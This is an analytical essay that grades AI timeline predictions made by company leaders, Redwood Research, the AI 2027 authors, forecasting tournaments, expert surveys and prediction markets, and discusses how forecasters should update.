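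Predictions of a fully automated loop by 2028 also assume that the acceleration will continue as people drop out of the research, and nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has seen that happen. Scientists from the companies are more careful when they write with outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and independent researchers including Geoffrey Hinton published a joint paper on the intelligence explosion (summarised in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They wrote that a year's worth of advances could take place in weeks, but that such an explosion was far from certain because limited computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it.

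Hinton has left Google and has no product to sell, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain his concern. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that forecasters outside the companies now think superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027, and a conflict of interest doesn't easily explain their view either. But these forecasters get much of their evidence from the companies, so their agreement is only partly independent.

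AI companies' predictions about replacing remote workers are very weak evidence. Their leaders have given no clear date for a drop-in AI worker, have no special knowledge of most offices, and have a product to sell to employers. Someone deciding whether an AI could run a payroll department would learn more from a department that had tried it.

Anthropic could make its statements much stronger evidence by publishing the forecasts behind its November statement, including the measure it uses, how much acceleration it expects and by what date. Others could then check within a year or so whether it was right.

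## How executives' past predictions turned out

Several predictions by AI company leaders have now reached their deadlines. To avoid picking only the embarrassing ones, this section counts a prediction if a company leader made it in public, gave a date that has now passed, and was talking about AI's general ability, its use at work or its role in research. Grades depend on the original wording, including any "may" or "could".

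This rule still over-represents bold claims. A leader's 2023 prediction that powerful AI would arrive in 2040 can't be graded yet, so the record consists mostly of people who expected fast progress. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on LessWrong, found that most of the predictions she had collected about 2025 overestimated AI. She also warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to have high expectations of AI.

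### General ability

In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years (August 2025 to August 2026) AI could seem like a "generally well educated human", even to someone who talked to it for an hour. He added that such an AI might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy.

Amodei's prediction was right as worded. The leading chatbots of 2025 and 2026 could keep up an hour's conversation on almost any subject. GPT-5's low score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale is weak evidence against the prediction, because one of the model's main weaknesses was long-term memory, which an hour's conversation barely tests. People who remember the prediction as "human-level AI by 2026" will think it failed. In the same interview, Amodei said he suspected the harder thresholds would also come "within a few years", which is too vague to grade.

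Musk has pushed back his date for AI smarter than any human by a year each year. In 2024 he said AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction jessicata graded as mostly false. In 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". In January 2026 he gave the end of 2027 as the latest date.

Musk's "for sure" deadline is the end of December 2026. AI can now solve some problems that the best mathematicians couldn't, but AI companies still rely on people to choose what to research, so it isn't smarter than everyone at everything. If what Musk predicted happens in 2027, his latest forecast will be right, but he shouldn't get much credit, because anyone who predicts "next year" every year will be right eventually.

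### Agents at work and new discoveries

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. By December this had come true for some programming. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that it had produced all of the roughly 40,000 lines of code he had added in the previous 30 days (quoted in Willison 2025). Employers were also paying for such agents. Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project.

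It is harder to show that company output changed in 2025. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, recorded in February 2026, Patel said he saw no renaissance of software in the wider world, and Amodei replied that adoption takes time. Altman's prediction, which he hedged with "may", was about half right.

Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, made a much stronger claim in 2025. He said that by the next year AI would probably be able to do any job "on the other side of a screen" better, faster and more cheaply, which would cover all remote work. Even if we give him until the end of December 2026, his prediction will almost certainly fail. AI engineers work at screens, and Anthropic, which could replace its own engineers more easily than anyone, wrote in November that its newest model didn't seem close to replacing its research staff.

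Altman's June 2025 prediction was more accurate. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could figure out novel insights. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

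One of the year's discoveries was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which someone found with the AI model Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July that brute force, or trying every possibility, was highly unlikely to have found it.

OpenAI's official forecast was too cautious, at least for mathematics. According to jessicata, the company said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI has since disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years, which is more than a very small discovery, so the forecast was about two years late. Mathematics may be an unusually easy case, because a computer can check a proof. Amodei said in February that his remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

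### Whether AI wrote 90% of the code

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all the code. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the main design decisions.

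He didn't say whose code he meant. In *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, Fore (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere, and a photo caption in the same article changed the "may" in his prediction about the following year to "will".

On that reading, the prediction failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported at the six-month mark that the industry had not reached 90%. According to TechSpot, Google put its share of AI-written code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F.

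Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested a more generous reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the prediction. He assumed that Amodei had meant Anthropic's own code. Even then, he estimated that AI was writing only about 50% of the lines that staff merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90%. His estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, because the company had not published a figure.

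The answer also depends on which lines people count. Programmers use many short scripts once and then throw them away, and AI writes most of these. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines in a week, half of them written by AI, and AI writes another 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI's share is 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (4,500 out of 5,000 lines). Greenblatt thought that AI's share of the code at Anthropic in autumn 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if every script that was at all useful counted. But he doubted that most people who heard the prediction had understood it that way.

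Amodei's account changed several times. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". By February 2026 he was saying that it had happened at Anthropic but was "a very weak criterion".

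Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to a footnote, the leaders' figure of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, and the 80% is conservative because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than typed by people.

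Some individual engineers reached that level earlier. In January 2026, Cherny said he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Greenblatt expected the AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the prediction. The May count fits the later part of that range. On the generous reading, Amodei was roughly three to nine months late. His prediction of "essentially all" code by March 2026 came true for some engineers but not for Anthropic as a whole.

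Greenblatt took Amodei's words to mean about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received, but not disastrous.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a more specific prediction in 2025. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects, not counting autocomplete. He would be right if AI wrote just over half of that code, but Meta would have to publish a count to settle it.

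Even if Amodei had been exactly right, people could easily have overestimated how much AI was speeding up engineers' work. In a second article, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of only 20–40% when AI was probably already writing most of their merged code. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, and AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Amodei similarly said in February 2026 that AI writing 90% of the lines was "worlds apart" from needing 90% fewer engineers. He put several stages between them, including AI doing 90% and then 100% of an engineer's present tasks from start to finish.

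### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman said on a livestream that OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described these as internal goals and said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates.

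On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal. The company used "intern" to mean AI that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had judged this by its own metrics.

The claim is plausible, but "intern" is not a demanding standard. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that Claude felt "like an intern in most areas", and that model could do far less. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Human interns also need help, so this doesn't disprove the claim. OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern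 Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

A company also has more control over meeting a goal than over whether a forecast comes true, because it can assign staff and computing power to the goal and decide what counts as success.

The second goal isn't due until March 2028, but its wording has already become easier to satisfy. In 2025 the goal was a "fully automated" researcher, according to Bellan's report. In September 2026 OpenAI described it as an automated researcher that can work "under human supervision". Depending on how much supervision that means, OpenAI could meet the newer version while people still chose the research directions, which would fall short of full recursive self-improvement. For that reason, the goal should be judged by its original wording in 2028.

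### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government recommendations on AI policy. In a blog post about them, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic was less definite in the submission itself, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also wrote there that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

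He then concluded from Anthropic's description that powerful AI would have to be able to automate AI research almost entirely, do nearly all the remote scientific research at most companies, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction therefore includes both the self-improvement claim and the remote-worker claim. He would count the prediction as false if AI clearly could do none of these things by the start of July 2027.

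Apart from Amodei's remarks about code, Anthropic hadn't said what to expect before powerful AI arrived, so Greenblatt built a timeline of the steps in between in November 2025. He started with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes about that capable in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025 stage, which left 27 months of progress to go. For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, that progress would have to happen in 17 months, so he shortened each remaining stage to about 60% of its length.

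| Date | Labour uplift for research engineers | What AI can usually do inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not applicable | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not applicable | Virtually all AI research |
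| March 2027 | Not applicable | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than existing trends. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, was on trend to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of what automating all engineering would require.

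He also doubted that faster engineering would close the gap. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70%. Once AI could do all the engineering, reaching powerful AI might still take one to four years. The counterargument he took most seriously was that AI could hardly act as a coding agent 18 months earlier, so a trend drawn through those early models might be a poor guide. Partly for that reason, he put a 15% chance on AI making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

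His own central forecast was that December 2026 would look much like what the table shows for March 2026, with a labour uplift of about 1.75 for research engineers and AI that could usually complete tasks nearly a day long.

Progress was faster than Greenblatt had forecast. In April 2026 he guessed, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that the uplift for research engineers was already about 1.75, though he had little confidence in the number. By June METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt's rule of thumb was to halve METR's figure for ordinary tasks inside an AI company, which gives about one working day. His forecast for December therefore came true roughly eight months early, and progress in the spring was close to the timeline he had constructed for Anthropic.

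The evidence about the June milestone is mixed. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt thought it was much lower, and wrote that if he believed the fourfold figure, he would expect the automated coder in about 1.3 years rather than 4. METR (2026) calculated that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output could mean a 2.75-fold uplift, close to the milestone, but only if researchers can't easily replace their other work with more coding.

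By September AI seems to have fallen behind the timeline, except on large software projects where it could easily check its own work. The timeline required AI to succeed at 90% of tasks that take a few weeks, but OpenAI's researchers were still stepping in on most of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. On the easily checked software projects, AI did extremely well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt reported that his agents had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on such projects after he spent an hour or two writing instructions. The AI can write tests, see which ones fail and keep trying, so it can usually recover from a bad early decision.

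The December milestone has almost certainly not been met. Anthropic's November statement about its research staff is hard to reconcile with AI doing virtually all the engineering, although it covers scientists as well as engineers.

The year therefore fell between the two forecasts. Greenblatt had written beforehand that if this happened, he should expect powerful AI sooner and Anthropic should probably expect it later. He then raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%. Amodei's date has moved somewhat later. According to a summary of *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in February 2026 he expected a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, a range that begins about where Anthropic's original range ended.

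Anthropic's prediction isn't due yet, but a lot would have to change in a few months for it to come true. In June the company wrote that Claude still had large gaps in judgement when choosing goals in engineering and research. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Greenblatt found that his agents often made poor choices or rated bad work as good, and that their judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks. Anthropic also predicted AI that can do most remote jobs, and nobody has shown that either.

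### Late is different from wrong

A prediction that comes true nine months after its deadline gets the same Brier score as one that never comes true, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to believe the forecaster's next prediction. AI's share of Anthropic's code kept rising after September 2025, so Amodei's prediction was right except for its timing. If the share had stalled at 50%, his reasoning would have been flawed too. Musk has never given a test for "smarter than any human", so nobody can tell whether his mistake is in his timing or his reasoning.

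A prediction that comes true late can still harm firms that act on it. A firm that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because of the prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code would have been short of staff that autumn, and probably for some time afterwards, since people still have to direct AI that writes most of the code.

Amodei's prediction about code gives a rough idea of how late other predictions might be. The midpoint of his three-to-six-month range was 4.5 months, and Greenblatt put the real figure at 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long. If Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI, made about two years ahead, is late by the same factor, powerful AI would arrive between early 2029 and early 2031. This estimate is weak because it rests on one case, and because some predictions erred in the other direction. OpenAI expected slower progress on discoveries than occurred,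 as did Greenblatt, a sceptic, on coding.

The predictions that came true, or nearly did, were mostly about a particular ability, often in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work. The clearest failures were predictions that AI would be better than people at everything or able to do every job done at a computer. A new claim that AI will soon do some measurable part of AI research is therefore worth taking seriously, though it may happen a year or so later than predicted. The executives' record gives much less reason to believe a date for replacing remote workers in general.

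## How outside forecasters have scored

People predicted human-level AI long before today's AI companies existed, and their record is poor. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when it would arrive. They couldn't tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. More than a third of the predictors placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whichever decade that was. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates hadn't yet passed.

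Forecasters who pick a date 20 years away can interest an audience without soon being proved wrong. People who forecast AGI for 2027 take that risk. Many of them also argue from measured trends, which others can check before 2027.

### The trends in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument of this kind in his 2024 essays. He soon started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he wasn't a disinterested outsider.

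He counted three sources of progress. Companies were training each new generation of models with more computation, roughly three times as much every year. Better algorithms were also reducing the computation needed for the same results, by his estimate about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, which on his figures grew about tenfold a year. The third source, which he called "unhobbling", was removing limits that keep people from getting full use out of a model. For example, a model does better at mathematics if it can work through a problem in steps before answering.

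Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027. He reasoned that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take AI from the level of a high-school student to that of an AI researcher.

That last step is the weakest. Computation can be measured in units, unlike school ages, so nobody can use the trend to work out where a second jump would end. You could accept all his figures for computation and still expect the AI of 2027 to be like an extraordinary student who can't run a research project.

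Aschenbrenner's predictions about computing clusters have held up fairly well. For 2026 he forecast a cluster that would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cost tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI planned to complete a site of more than a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. But it is unclear whether larger clusters have led to larger training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that by February 2026 no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They were very unsure of this, but if they are right, recent progress owes more to algorithms and unhobbling than Aschenbrenner expected.

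He was somewhat too optimistic about revenue. He extrapolated OpenAI's early growth and predicted that a single large technology company would be selling AI at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours who has scored many AI forecasts, puts Anthropic's rate at around $65 billion a year in September. By the end of October it had reached $81 billion. If Anthropic kept up its third-quarter growth of 47%, it would pass $100 billion around the end of December, about six months later than forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic combined had passed that figure by July.

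Coding agents are now far better than Devin, the early agent Aschenbrenner pointed to in 2024. Nobody has shown the drop-in remote worker he forecast, but his forecast runs until the end of 2027. He also expected openly released models to fall far behind the companies' secret ones, but the open models have stayed within months of them.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the scenario, unreliable AI agents go on sale in mid-2025, and OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres yet late that year. AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of that year. The scenario includes many specific numbers so that people can grade it later.

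People took AI 2027 seriously partly because of a blog post Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports to China, and models that reason in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses. The export limits came in late 2022 and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, both earlier than his predictions of mid-2024 and 2025. A predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote AI 2027, so the blog's assessment isn't independent.

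Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions themselves. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated how fast actual progress had been compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
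| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Steady growth in computing power | Mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run |
| AI noticeably speeds up AI research | Behind schedule |

Overall, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in. Todd gives a range of 70–90%.

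The exact figure depends on judgment calls. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories. Weighting every prediction equally would have given 75% in February. They had also published a faulty graph of METR's time horizon alongside the scenario. Progress was 0.66 times the pace on that graph but 1.04 times the pace in the model behind the scenario. AI's effect on research speed was behind the forecast mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

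In the scenario, AI automates coding about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would arrive in August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later dates than the 65% calculation gives, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because computing power and research staff probably can't keep growing so quickly.

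Slower progress was also roughly what Kokotajlo expected. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In the scenario, AI reaches about that level in September 2027. If progress were steady, Kokotajlo's median would imply about 74% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's about 39%. The grade for 2025 fits Kokotajlo's median better than Lifland's.

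Still, the predictions for 2025 were the easy ones to get right. The disputed claim in *AI 2027* is that AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of it, which happens in 2027 in the scenario.

### Dates that moved both ways

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the two forecasters' median forecasts for AGI going back several years. They use AGI to mean what the group now calls top-expert-dominating AI. The figures in the spring 2026 row are calculated from the shift of about 1.5 years that the group reported then.

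| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Spring 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. In November Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Several newspapers then exaggerated the delay by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with new medians, or by attributing a website's default forecast to Kokotajlo when it used Lifland's assumptions.

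In early 2026 the dates moved earlier again, partly because the time horizon was growing faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the ability he thought an automated coder would need, from succeeding on 80% of tasks that take a person three years to succeeding on 80% of tasks that take one year. The AI Futures Project explains that he did this because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change was a judgement about what the job requires rather than the result of a measurement. At one doubling every four months, it alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

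The largest change in these forecasts came on November 10, 2026. Until then, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all expect one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They had calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

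Croxton reports that Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

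### Responsive or unreliable

Forecasts that move in both directions are better than forecasts that only move one way, because a forecaster who can already tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. The AI Futures Project has done well on this test since April 2025. It published a later forecast, which embarrassed it in the press, and then reversed the delay when the evidence changed.

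How far a forecast moves also matters. Suppose you give a yes-or-no event a probability p, keep revising it, and eventually learn the answer. If you use evidence correctly, no revision is predictable in advance, so the variances of the revisions add up to the variance of the outcome:

Average total of the squared changes = p × (1 − p)

If a well-calibrated forecast starts at 20%, the squares of its later changes should add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. A single jump to 60% already reaches that average, because 0.4² is also 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% again has reached three times the average before learning whether the event happened. That could be bad luck on one question, but someone who does it on most questions is overreacting to news.

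The formula doesn't work with medians, so a fair test would need the probability the group gave to one fixed event at every update. Ryan Greenblatt's revision that spring is easier to judge. He raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%, which used about 0.02 of an allowance of 0.13, although he added in a Redwood Research post that his guesses were unstable.

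The 4% figure is a more serious problem for the group's method. Well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes see events they gave a 4% chance, but such a surprise should still reduce trust in the model. If you had been 80% confident in the model, and the alternatives gave the acceleration a 30% chance, seeing it should lower your confidence in the model to about 35% (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, against 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06).

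Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why. But they still used it for one of their new forecasts. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That forecast relies on the model being right about what follows an event to which it gave a very low probability. Their simpler extrapolations don't have that problem, and most gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

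Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters reacted too strongly and too one-sidedly to METR's measurements of how far one company had automated its AI research. Many people who expect AGI late already doubted that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become good at everything else, because it might lack data from other fields, and METR's findings don't bear on that doubt. He adds that evidence on the other side got much less attention. Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals' public models in the autumn although its research seemed less automated than Anthropic's, which is hard to explain if automated research determines which company leads.

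Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months and forecasters should already have moved part of the way. The AI Futures Project's record fits this criticism, since it has responded quickly to published measurements and given less weight to what the companies say. Its updates are a good guide to how the latest evidence looks to people who follow it closely. But its median forecast has moved by years within months, so its dates should be read with a margin of at least a few years.

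### Forecasters who expected too little

Cautious forecasters have also made large mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including both superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts in fields such as AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions whose answers became known.

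One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were therefore about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

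They also underestimated AI on three written tests. Across all four questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts assigned 24.6%. These results aren't fully independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of language models could produce all of them. But the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture to be far more extensive by 2024 than they were.

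The underestimates continued after 2022. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that level by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

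Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60% for AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. People had solved one of these seven problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the outcome that the panel considered more likely than not came more than 13 years before the forecast's deadline, and the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

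At least one forecast for 2025 was too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that participants in a separate survey expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the best score was 81%. The same participants underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that people who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well. That reading works for measurable skills such as coding, but much less well for the leaders' claims about AI doing every job, such as Mostaque's.

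### Surveys, panels and markets

Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT was released between them. The AI Futures Project is therefore not the only forecaster whose dates have swung widely. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

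The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026, in a round completed by 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the first round. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. This demanding definition is close to the remote-worker claim.

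The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. If a typical expert sees an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes this century, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. Without that assumption, the expert's median would be in the late 2050s. The same calculation gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

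Also, the panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it does. Both medians are 21 to 24 years away, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common. That is a reason to ask what the panel based its dates on, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The panel's forecasts of near-term progress have also been slow. In the same round, the experts' median forecast was that AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

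People have also misread the panel's results in the other direction. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that experts gave the technology leaders' rapid timeline only a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) points out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid progress" best matched events. The answer would be 23% even if every member were certain that exactly 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and nobody thought a majority might. The slowest scenario was itself close to AGI, so even members who expected very little progress had to choose a fast one. The institute later corrected its wording.

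In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the central estimates for AGI from these markets, and from models based on computing power, were in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people don't bet money, the estimated time until AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five under some definitions.

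Market prices for events far in the future need some correction before they can be read as probabilities. Suppose a contract pays $1 in nine years if AGI has arrived, and you think the chance is 60%. If you could earn 4% a year elsewhere, you shouldn't pay more than 42 cents (0.60 / 1.04⁹), so if every trader agreed with you, the market would show 42%. The traders and whoever decides the payout also have to agree on what counts as AGI.

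80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years. It judged none of the groups especially reliable, and concluded that their forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive before 2030 nor rule it out.

### Does a good short-term record carry over?

The 2022 tournament gives little support for adopting the AGI date of whoever predicted the last few years best. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that continued the existing trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

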